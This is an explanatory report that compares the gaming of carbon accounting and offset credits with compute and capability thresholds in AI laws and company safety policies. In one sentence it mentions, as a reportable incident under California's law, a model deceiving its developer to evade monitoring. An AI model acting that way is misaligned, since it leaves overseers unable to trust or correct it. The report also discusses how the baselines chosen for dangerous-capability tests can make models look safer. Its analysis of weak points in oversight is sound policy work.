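# Gaming of carbon accounting metrics and its warnings for AI thresholds

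## How carbon is counted and how AI laws set thresholds

Carbon accounting estimates how much greenhouse gas an activity, company or country emits. Since the 1990s, governments have based taxes, trading schemes and reporting duties on these estimates, and companies have used them to back claims such as "net zero". The reported figures have often improved without any improvement in the atmosphere. The European Union and three American states now regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, placing duties on developers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers' own safety policies rely on test scores. These AI rules are only a few years old, so the carbon record is a reasonable place to look for ways such measures go wrong.

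### Why rules act on proxies

Regulators cannot directly measure the global warming a factory causes, because its carbon dioxide (CO2) mixes with everyone else's, the warming takes decades, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. The American AI laws described below aim to prevent disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Lawmakers want duties to begin before such a disaster happens, when there is no damage to count. Both kinds of rule therefore use a proxy, a quantity that officials can count and that they expect to rise and fall with the harm. This quantity is the metric, and a threshold is a value of the metric at which duties begin.

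A good proxy has a real link to the harm, is cheap to measure, and is hard to improve without reducing the harm. These demands conflict, because the measures closest to the harm tend to be expensive, late and open to argument. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the metric that AI laws now use, which is the amount of computation used to train a model. They accept that risk estimates and tests of a model's abilities would track danger better, but argue that a regulator needs a first filter that works early and cheaply. They also want a metric that outsiders, such as data centre owners, can check, and that rises with cost, so that small firms are not covered.

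California's legislature wrote part of the same list into its AI statute. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, directs the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that let a developer know early whether the law applies, that are simple to use, and that outsiders can verify. Outside verification guards against false reporting, but none of these criteria addresses lawful ways of avoiding the definition.

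### Counting carbon

Almost all carbon accounting rests on one multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity is a quantity recorded on a meter or an invoice, such as litres of fuel or tonnes of cement. The emission factor is the assumed quantity of gas released per unit of activity. Burning a cubic metre of natural gas releases about 2 kilograms of CO2, so a factory that burns 5 million cubic metres in a year reports about 10,000 tonnes. Other gases must also be converted into CO2 equivalents, with a tonne of methane counting as roughly 28 tonnes of CO2 over a century.

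The reliability of a calculated emissions figure depends mostly on the emission factor used. When gas burns, nearly all its carbon leaves as CO2, so the factor can be worked out from chemistry to within a few per cent. The factor for methane leaking from pipeline valves is an average from valves tested in the past, and a particular valve may leak many times that amount or nothing. Some large power stations measure the gas in the chimney instead of using factors, but most of the figures that companies and countries publish are calculated from factors.

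An inventory is the sum of these products over a year for every source inside a chosen boundary. Without a cap or a tax, the factory's only expense is compiling the inventory. Under a cap, the government fixes the total tonnes for a whole group of emitters and issues that many allowances. The factory must hand in 10,000 of them, and can buy more or sell any it doesn't need. The EU has run such a scheme for power stations and heavy industry since 2005. A tax fixes the price per tonne but not the total emitted. At 50 euros a tonne, the factory owes 500,000 euros.

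Credits are harder to verify than emissions. Suppose the factory installs heat pumps and cuts its gas use from 5 million cubic metres to 3 million, which lowers its emissions from 10,000 tonnes to 6,000. Under a crediting scheme, it could sell the 4,000-tonne difference to another firm, which would set it against its own emissions. But the difference is real only if the factory would otherwise have kept burning 5 million cubic metres. That figure, called the baseline, is an estimate of what would have happened, so it can't be checked against a meter reading.

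### Gaming, fraud and drift

Gaming a metric means making a lawful choice that improves the metric without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies follow, has long let a company in Germany buy certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric dam and report zero emissions for the electricity the company uses. The dam may be fifty years old and would have run without the sale, and power stations on the German grid burn as much fuel as before. The standard also requires a second figure that ignores certificates, but the company can choose which figure to advertise.

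Fraud is false reporting of the metric. In March 2022, China's environment ministry accused four consultancies of falsifying data for the country's new carbon market, partly by tampering with coal samples and laboratory reports. The carbon content of coal is used to calculate the emission factor, so a sample doctored to show less carbon lowers a power station's reported emissions even though its actual emissions are unchanged.

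Drift happens when a metric stops tracking its target because of technical or economic changes that nobody made to evade the rule. Until 2022, the standard procedure for checking whether new homes in England met the energy rules counted 0.519 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of grid electricity and 0.216 for gas. The electricity figure was about right when officials chose it. Then, for reasons unrelated to the building rules, most of the country's coal plants closed and wind farms opened, and by 2021 the true figure was close to 0.2. The procedure still treated electric heating as more than twice as dirty as gas, which steered builders towards gas boilers.

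Fraud, gaming and drift need different remedies. Inspectors and penalties can deal with fraud, but not with gaming, where everyone has obeyed the rule and somebody has to rewrite it. Drift needs only an official with the authority to keep updating a number.

Goodhart's law also concerns gaming. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, was writing about the money supply when he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before there is a rule, people choose fuels and suppliers for their own reasons, and the metric records the result. Once money depends on the metric, they look for the cheapest way to improve it. The metric still works quite well as a target if the cheapest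 way is to burn less gas, but not if it is to buy a certificate from an old dam. Strathern's sentence is therefore too strong as a general rule, because whether a metric works as a target depends on the cheapest way to improve it.

### Counting computation

An AI language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

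For most language models a good approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the arithmetic per parameter per token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations more. (Some models use only a part of their parameters on any one token, and for these N is the part in use.)

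Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. The model passed the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

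Another way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 such chips about a year. A real training run would take longer because chips sit idle part of the time, waiting for data. The two methods should roughly agree, so anyone with access to a data centre's records can check the developer's figure.

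The compute formula, like the carbon one, multiplies an activity (parameters times tokens) by a factor (6). For a plain training run, that factor is about as reliable as the one for burning gas. But unlike a tonne of CO2, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, 10^25 operations have no fixed effect. Compute is related to danger only through a series of tendencies, each weaker than the one before. A model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws". Models with smaller errors tend to have more abilities, and more capable models tend to offer more to criminals and to attract more users, so more depends on them when they fail. Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. They cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can raise ability as much as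 a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

They make a stronger case that training compute resists manipulation. A developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold ends up with a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. In Goodhart's terms, the easiest way to lower the number would also lower the harm. But they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so the protection depends on how many other ways there are to build a capable model with a small compute count. They class the steady improvement of algorithms, which lets developers do more with the same arithmetic over time, as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention, which this report calls drift.

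### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities can't be measured before a model exists, so Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, also describes a lower threshold. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose once its training compute passes 10^23 FLOP. Its provider must then provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

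The developer of a model above the higher threshold must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and for producing artificial training data. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main training run. Their reasons were that fine-tuning in 2024 usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, and that other firms often do it later.

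The European threshold is a presumption that a developer can rebut. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the developer must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on grounds such as its number of users. On paper, then, mistakes in either direction can be corrected. By Rijo's account, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, from 12 developers, by June 2025.

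### The American threshold

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and share their safety test results. No model on the market had yet reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order, but state bills still used the number. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it or for the European figure. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals about twenty months of growth.

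California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the template for the other states. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that users can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications counts towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run intended to exceed that threshold, so it cannot delay that status by leaving the run unfinished.

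Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

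The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements therefore depend on both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Its report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another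 reasonable schedule that it sets.

Revenue is a second metric, a proxy for the ability to bear compliance costs that is unrelated to danger. The wording on affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But a new laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales could still train a model using more than 10^26 operations and owe only the light duties.

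New York started from a different design. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed on December 19, 2025, also set a $100 million threshold for compute cost and included a clause on distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. The governor had already negotiated changes with legislators, and the final signature came on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment dropped both provisions and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's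 costs, and universities doing academic research are exempt.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It keeps the same two tests and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which the developer chooses and pays. The state senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and from tying the fee to the findings. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), judges that the three states together have set a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will sell them everywhere.

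| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
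| Largest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework from 2028 |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress as of December 4, 2026: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but none has become law.

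The state laws apply their threshold more rigidly than the EU does. Exceeding 10^25 in the EU only shifts the burden of proof, whereas the three states make 10^26 part of the legal definition. Developers there cannot exempt a model above the threshold by showing that it is harmless, and regulators cannot designate a dangerous model below it. California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models. Its legislature acknowledged in the law's preamble that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The Commission and the states have ways to revisit their thresholds, but people disagree about whether such crude thresholds are worth having at all.

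These thresholds also create a different incentive from most carbon rules. Under a carbon tax every tonne costs the same, so the factory gains a little from each tonne it removes from its count, whatever its total. A developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on all the duties at once, and further computation adds none, so only developers near the threshold have a reason to trim their count. The duties are also fairly cheap for the largest companies to meet, since they consist mostly of disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California's law sets no safety standard that a frontier model has to meet before release.

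### Company capability thresholds

The thresholds closest to such a standard are ones the companies wrote themselves. Rijo describes the main examples. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels modeled on the containment levels for biological laboratories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind lists Critical Capability Levels and assigns a security tier to each. Developers determine which thresholds a model has reached by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for instance, whether the model gives meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology when it released the model in August 2025.

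A capability threshold measures something much closer to the harm than a count of training operations does, and crossing one is supposed to bring actual safeguards. It is weaker on the other requirements. Testers can apply it only once a model exists, the tests take skill and money, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. The most serious weakness is that the company has an interest in the outcome and usually chooses the test, runs it and decides what counts as a pass, whereas counting training operations leaves much less room for judgement.

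Heim and Koessler recommend using compute first, to identify models that need a regulator's attention, and then capability tests, to decide which safeguards each model needs. The state laws come close to this. A large developer that crosses 10^26 operations must publish its own capability thresholds and abide by them, and New York can fine a company that breaks its own framework. The company chooses the thresholds and may change them if it publishes a justification. The carbon equivalent would be a factory that sets its own emissions limit while the state checks that it complies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this arrangement, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that lawmakers still lack the evidence to write good rules themselves. The report also stresses verification, and calls for California to strengthen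 its capacity to evaluate models and to get fuller information about serious incidents.

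## Offset credits and the baselines behind them

A factory that sells credits for its new heat pumps has to estimate how much gas it would otherwise have burned. Carbon markets have issued about 5.9 billion credits since 2005, each based on an estimate like this. *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026) attributes the largest share, nearly 2.5 billion, to the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set up the CDM so that rich countries could meet their emissions targets partly by paying for cuts in poorer ones. Private programmes such as Verra and Gold Standard now issue more credits than the United Nations, mostly to companies that want to call themselves carbon neutral.

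### How a credit is calculated

Crediting programmes differ in detail but share one sum:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is the estimate of emissions without the project, and leakage is any rise that the project causes somewhere else.

Suppose a project has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes, emits 80,000 and causes no leakage. It earns 20,000 credits. If it would have emitted 83,000 tonnes without the credits, it has cut only 3,000. If a buyer then uses the credits to emit 20,000 tonnes it would otherwise have cut, total emissions are 17,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the trade.

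The baseline in this example is about a fifth too high, yet the project earns nearly seven credits for every tonne it cuts. Credits are a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one can exceed the true difference. In an ordinary emissions inventory, an error of a fifth in the emission factor changes the total by only a fifth.

### How many credits were real

Researchers can test a baseline afterwards if they find something to compare the project with, such as similar forests whose owners never joined. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 such studies, covering 2,346 projects, in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They accepted randomised trials, comparisons with similar land or facilities outside the scheme, records of the same facility before it earned credits, and checks of a developer's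 assumptions against published science. For each type of project they calculated an "offset achievement ratio", the real emissions cut divided by the credits issued. The invented project above would score 15 per cent.

| Project type | What earns the credits | Offset achievement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | Replacing electricity from fossil fuels | 0% |
| Improved forest management, United States | Storing more carbon in managed forests | 0% |
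| Cookstoves | Burning less firewood | 11% |
| SF6 destruction | Burning off an industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | Protecting forest that would have been cleared | 25% |
| HFC-23 destruction | Burning off another industrial waste gas | 68% |

These projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued at the time. Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million of the projects' credits did not represent real emissions cuts, an amount larger than Germany's annual emissions.

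The two zeros in the table mean that the studies found no statistically significant effect, which the calculation treats as no effect at all. The figure for Chinese wind comes from a single study. Wind, forest management and avoided deforestation make up 722 million of the 812 million, so the total depends heavily on them. The team regards 812 million as a lower bound because the calculation leaves out forests that later burn and emission cuts that two parties both claim. The team found no suitable study of landfill gas projects, which other reviewers rate among the better ones. The overall ratio of about one in six therefore describes the project types that researchers have examined and may not hold for the rest of the market.

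### Where the excess comes from

Crediting rules try to exclude projects that would have gone ahead without revenue from credits, a requirement called additionality. Additionality is hard to establish, as wind farms show. Chan and Huenteler, the source of the Chinese figure, compared wind farms with and without CDM support and found no significant evidence that the supported ones were less profitable. In India, developers had built some farms without credits on less windy sites further from the grid, which suggests that many of the better-placed farms didn't need credits either. Probst and colleagues explain that credits bring in little money compared with electricity sales, and that their price swings too much for banks to lend against that income.

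Verra and Gold Standard have stopped registering most new projects of this kind. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) points out that both still issue credits to the old ones, and that a newer body, the Global Carbon Council, accepts projects that others turn away.

Firms under California's emissions cap may cover a small part of their obligations with credits, most of which come from forests across the United States. To avoid judging each project's intentions, the state usually sets the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in that region. If the average is 100 tonnes, an owner whose forest holds 130 tonnes a hectare after decades of light logging can enrol and earn credits for the extra 30 tonnes without changing anything. An owner whose forest holds 70 would earn nothing and stays out. The baseline in this example is exactly right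 on average, but none of the credits represents carbon stored because of the program.

Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the people who need to do least to qualify. The zero in the table comes from two forest studies. The larger one compared 90 projects in California's programme with similar land. The enrolled forests had lower harvest rates than the baseline land for decades before they joined. Over the first five years, there was less logging in forests owned by timber investment firms and more in those of other owners, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. The second study, of 16 projects inside California, also found no sign of extra carbon or reduced harvesting.

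*Academics once again find California forest offset protocol lacks additionality* (Pinto, 2023) reports that California's regulator responded that the larger study had potential biases. Five years is also a short part of a 100-year commitment. But early credits let buyers emit now, and a change in forest management in forty years doesn't offset those emissions today. Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* proposes adjusting the averages for local geography and tree species. That would shrink the gap between a forest and its baseline, although owners would still know more about their own plans than any average can reflect.

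Projects that do reduce emissions can still earn too many credits, because their developers choose many of the numbers used in the calculation. A cookstove project estimates how many households use the new stove, how much wood each one saves, and how much of that wood would not have grown back. These estimates are multiplied together, so if all three are double the true value, the project earns eight times the correct number of credits. Aung and colleagues ran a randomised trial of one approved project in India, giving efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households. Two in five of those households also kept using their old stove, and the group as a whole did not burn significantly less wood. Probst and colleagues report that the risk of over-crediting is lowest with a Gold Standard method that meters the fuel or the stove directly.

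For avoided deforestation, the developer picks a reference area and assumes that the protected forest would otherwise have been cleared at that area's past rate. West and colleagues compared projects with land outside them and estimated that 8 per cent of the credits reflected real reductions. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues estimated 42 per cent for a partly different set of projects. For the 26 projects that both teams examined, their averages were 10.5 and 18.5 per cent, and their results for individual projects agreed only moderately. Independent researchers can therefore tell that a group of projects earned far too many credits, but they can't say with confidence how many any one project should have earned.

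Carbon stored in a forest can also escape in a fire as soon as next summer, while CO2 from a power station stays in the air for centuries. Programmes hold back some credits as insurance against such losses, but *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* argues that the state's reserve is too small. Holm and colleagues rechecked the risk assessments of 57 forestry projects and found that developers had received 26.5 per cent more credits than prudent insurance would allow.

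Two parties may also count the same tonne. More than half of cookstove projects operate in areas where other projects sell credits for protecting the forest, so when a household burns less wood, both projects can claim the carbon that stays in the trees. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that sells a credit to another must add the tonne back to its own emissions. Broekhoff and colleagues note that this rule does not cover a separate class of credits for voluntary buyers.

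Outside auditors check nearly all these claims, but the project developer usually chooses and pays them. Romm and colleagues describe a sample of projects under Joint Implementation, Kyoto's crediting scheme for countries that had their own targets. Of the projects that the largest auditor approved, 77 per cent had implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12 per cent for the other auditors. The largest auditor handled the projects that earned 78 per cent of the scheme's credits, and its market share was growing.

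Buyers have little reason to complain about a credit with no real emissions reduction behind it, because it comes with the same certificate as any other credit and is cheaper. The 20 largest corporate users of credits between 2020 and 2023 got 87 per cent of their credits from project types with a high risk of over-crediting.

### The HFC-23 factories

Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, usually between 1.5 and 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. Under the CDM, a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed, because scientists then estimated that a tonne of the gas warmed the planet as much as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, put the price of an incinerator at about $13.6 million. The smallest of the 12 projects they study was expected to earn 2.1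 million credits a year by destroying about 180 tonnes of gas. At the 2008 price of around $20, those credits would have brought in $42 million a year. Every eligible factory joined, even though China taxed such revenue at 65 per cent.

Regulators had foreseen some of the danger. They admitted only factories with at least three years of operation before 2005, so nobody could build a new one to earn credits. They also capped each factory's yearly credits at its highest recent output of HCFC-22 multiplied by its lowest recent waste ratio, or by 3 per cent if that was lower. But they announced the scheme in 2003 and used output figures up to the end of 2004. A factory could therefore raise its cap for years to come by producing more in 2004, and Michael Wara, an environmental lawyer at Stanford, found evidence that factories did.

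Once crediting began, some factories adjusted production to fit the crediting rules. Two made less waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. One of them and a third plant sharply cut or stopped refrigerant production after reaching their yearly caps, which suggests that the waste gas had become worth more to them than the refrigerant.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, uses a simple game to argue that better baselines would not have solved this. A developer can run a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes, or 10,000 with an incinerator, or can invest instead in something that emits 2,000. The plant is profitable only if it earns credits. The CDM's board would prefer the cleaner investment and may announce that it will refuse the credits. But once the plant is running, refusing them would leave emissions at 100,000 tonnes and granting them would cut emissions to 10,000,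 so the board grants them. The developer knows this beforehand and runs the plant, even if the board knows the true baseline perfectly.

Calel's game leaves out the buyer, who may emit another 90,000 tonnes against the credits. If the board counted those emissions, it would gain nothing by giving in, and its threat to refuse would be more believable. The game fits a board that considers only the factory. Calel would prefer a board that can bind itself to refuse, or an international fund that pays for incinerators directly.

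Russian factories went further under Joint Implementation, where host countries approved their own projects and 97 per cent of credits never went through international review. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three Russian projects removed from their documents the safeguards that had limited how much waste gas they could claim for. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the factories' records in 2015 and found that waste gas had risen to unprecedented levels without a matching rise in useful output. At one plant, waste sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) rose from 2 to 16.9 per cent of useful production. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

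The factories did burn the extra gas. The harm arose because other countries bought the credits and used them in place of their own cuts, as Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. Schneider called the lack of review a loophole in Kyoto's rules. On that reading, the factories were gaming the metric without needing to commit fraud.

Munnings and colleagues defend the CDM's HFC-23 projects, though not the Russian ones. Demand for refrigerant was growing quickly, and the caps stayed fixed. A factory that would have released more and more HFC-23 without the scheme was therefore destroying gas for which it earned nothing, and this under-crediting has to go into the account beside the over-crediting. Their estimates for the scheme as it actually ran depend on what the factories would otherwise have done:

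| Assumed emissions without credits | Credits with no real cut (tonnes of HFC-23) | Real cuts with no credit (tonnes of HFC-23) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, as factories install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | About 118 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent more |
| Modest growth until 2008, then flat | 5,926 | 5,941 | Roughly nil |
| Growing throughout | 187 | 34,187 | About 503 million tonnes less |

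They consider the middle row most likely and conclude that the projects did little net harm. That row rests on one industry expert's view of how a single factory might grow. The top row looks the least plausible, since they knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed an incinerator without credits. The projects may therefore have done some good overall, despite the gaming. But they are a poor model for other credits. Factories accepted strict caps only because destroying HFC-23 costs so little, and Munnings and colleagues warn that most other projects would not have taken part under such caps. The top and bottom rows also differ by more than 600 million tonnes, even though they cover only 12 factories with well-documented output and a single chimney gas.

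The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. The CDM's board had tightened its method, but most factories never used the new version, because demand for credits had disappeared and they stopped claiming them.

### Whether better rules would help

Romm and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and call many of these faults intractable. The CDM had more oversight than any other programme of its day, and California designed its programme to avoid the CDM's mistakes, yet both over-credited on a large scale. One study they cite matched Chinese manufacturers' CDM applications to the firms' own accounts. It concluded that adverse selection would persist even with nearly perfect monitoring of equipment and emissions, because regulators cannot see everything that goes into an investment decision.

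They would stop using forest protection, forest management, renewable energy and soil carbon as offsets. Landfill gas and carefully measured cookstoves could stay because their faults look fixable. They want buyers to turn to permanent removal of CO2 from the air, but admit that the two leading technologies captured only about 0.001 per cent of global emissions in 2023. For conservation and clean energy they suggest "contributions", where a company pays for a project without subtracting anything from its own emissions, so an inflated baseline would waste money but wouldn't allow more pollution.

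Broekhoff and colleagues accept most of this evidence and draw a milder conclusion. In their view, adverse selection and conflicts of interest are problems of design. Programmes have often chosen lenient rules because they also wanted cheap credits, plenty of projects, and money for causes that politicians like. Stricter rules would lose some good projects along with the bad. They point to the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which has assessed crediting methods against a set of principles since 2023, and to agencies that rate individual projects. Credits with the council's label sell at a premium. The United Nations has also replaced the CDM with a new mechanism that requires baselines to be adjusted downwards, and it issued its first credits in early 2026. (Broekhoff advises the Integrity Council and a ratings agency under contracts with his employer.)

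The premium shows that some buyers will pay for a label, which is new and encouraging, but it doesn't show that the label picks out real cuts. Two members of the council's expert panel resigned in November 2024 over its approval of forestry methods that, in their view, did not deal properly with over-crediting. The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Broekhoff and colleagues also concede that nobody has found a good way to screen out wind and solar farms that would have been built anyway. The record supports credits for projects that have no other source of income and whose results can be metered. For forests and wind farms, even with better rules, someone would still have to guess what the owner would have done without the credits.

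### Baselines in AI rules

Developers cannot buy credits to stay under any of the compute thresholds in the European and American laws. A developer that uses 2 × 10^26 operations cannot pay a rival to train less and then report half the figure. Tradable compute permits exist only as proposals. Training compute is also a count of operations already performed, so calculating it doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without the model. That makes the AI laws harder to game than carbon crediting in this respect.

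Illinois nevertheless lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, which is also a weakness of the credit market. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors of carbon projects did, even when the fee cannot depend on the findings.

AI companies also use counterfactual baselines when they test their own models for safety. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers measure "uplift", which is how much better people perform with the model than without it. The baseline is how well people perform without the model. A higher baseline makes the model look safer, just as a carbon project looks better when the emissions expected without it are higher.

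*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with a group that could use the internet but not the models. This is better evidence than most carbon projects can offer, because the trial observed its baseline directly. As with the Chinese wind farms, though, failing to detect an effect in a sample of this size doesn't prove that there is none.

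Randomisation also leaves open what the comparison group may use. A group limited to textbooks might do worse than one with last year's AI model, which would make the uplift from the model being tested look larger. Both comparisons would be honest, but a company could choose the one that gave the result it wanted.

The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. In an invented example, 5 per cent of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, each year's model adds 3 percentage points, and a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds 5 points or more.

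| Year | Success with the newest model | Gain over the previous year's tools | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |

The safeguards begin in the second year if models are compared with a fixed baseline without AI, but they never begin if the baseline is the previous year's tools, even though four times as many novices now succeed. Each model passes as harmless because the one before it did. If the baseline rises because other companies keep releasing models, this is drift. A company that includes its own earlier models in the baseline is closer to the refrigerant factory that ran harder in 2004, since its past conduct sets the standard by which it is later judged.

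Some AI companies have guarded against baselines that shift as other models improve. Anthropic's original 2023 policy compared its models with search engines and textbooks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, much as the Kyoto Protocol measured emissions against 1990. By contrast, Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model is less likely to meet that test once rival models can do the same.

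OpenAI's framework measured danger against a fixed baseline but allowed the required safeguards to change. If another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small in that case.

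This reverses the argument from additionality by excusing a harm because it would have happened anyway. The reasoning can be sound for a single decision. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding one more may protect nobody, and a company that ignored this would give something up for little benefit. The reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it, because each relaxation changes the baseline for the others. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would slow this loosening if the company judged its own compliance strictly.

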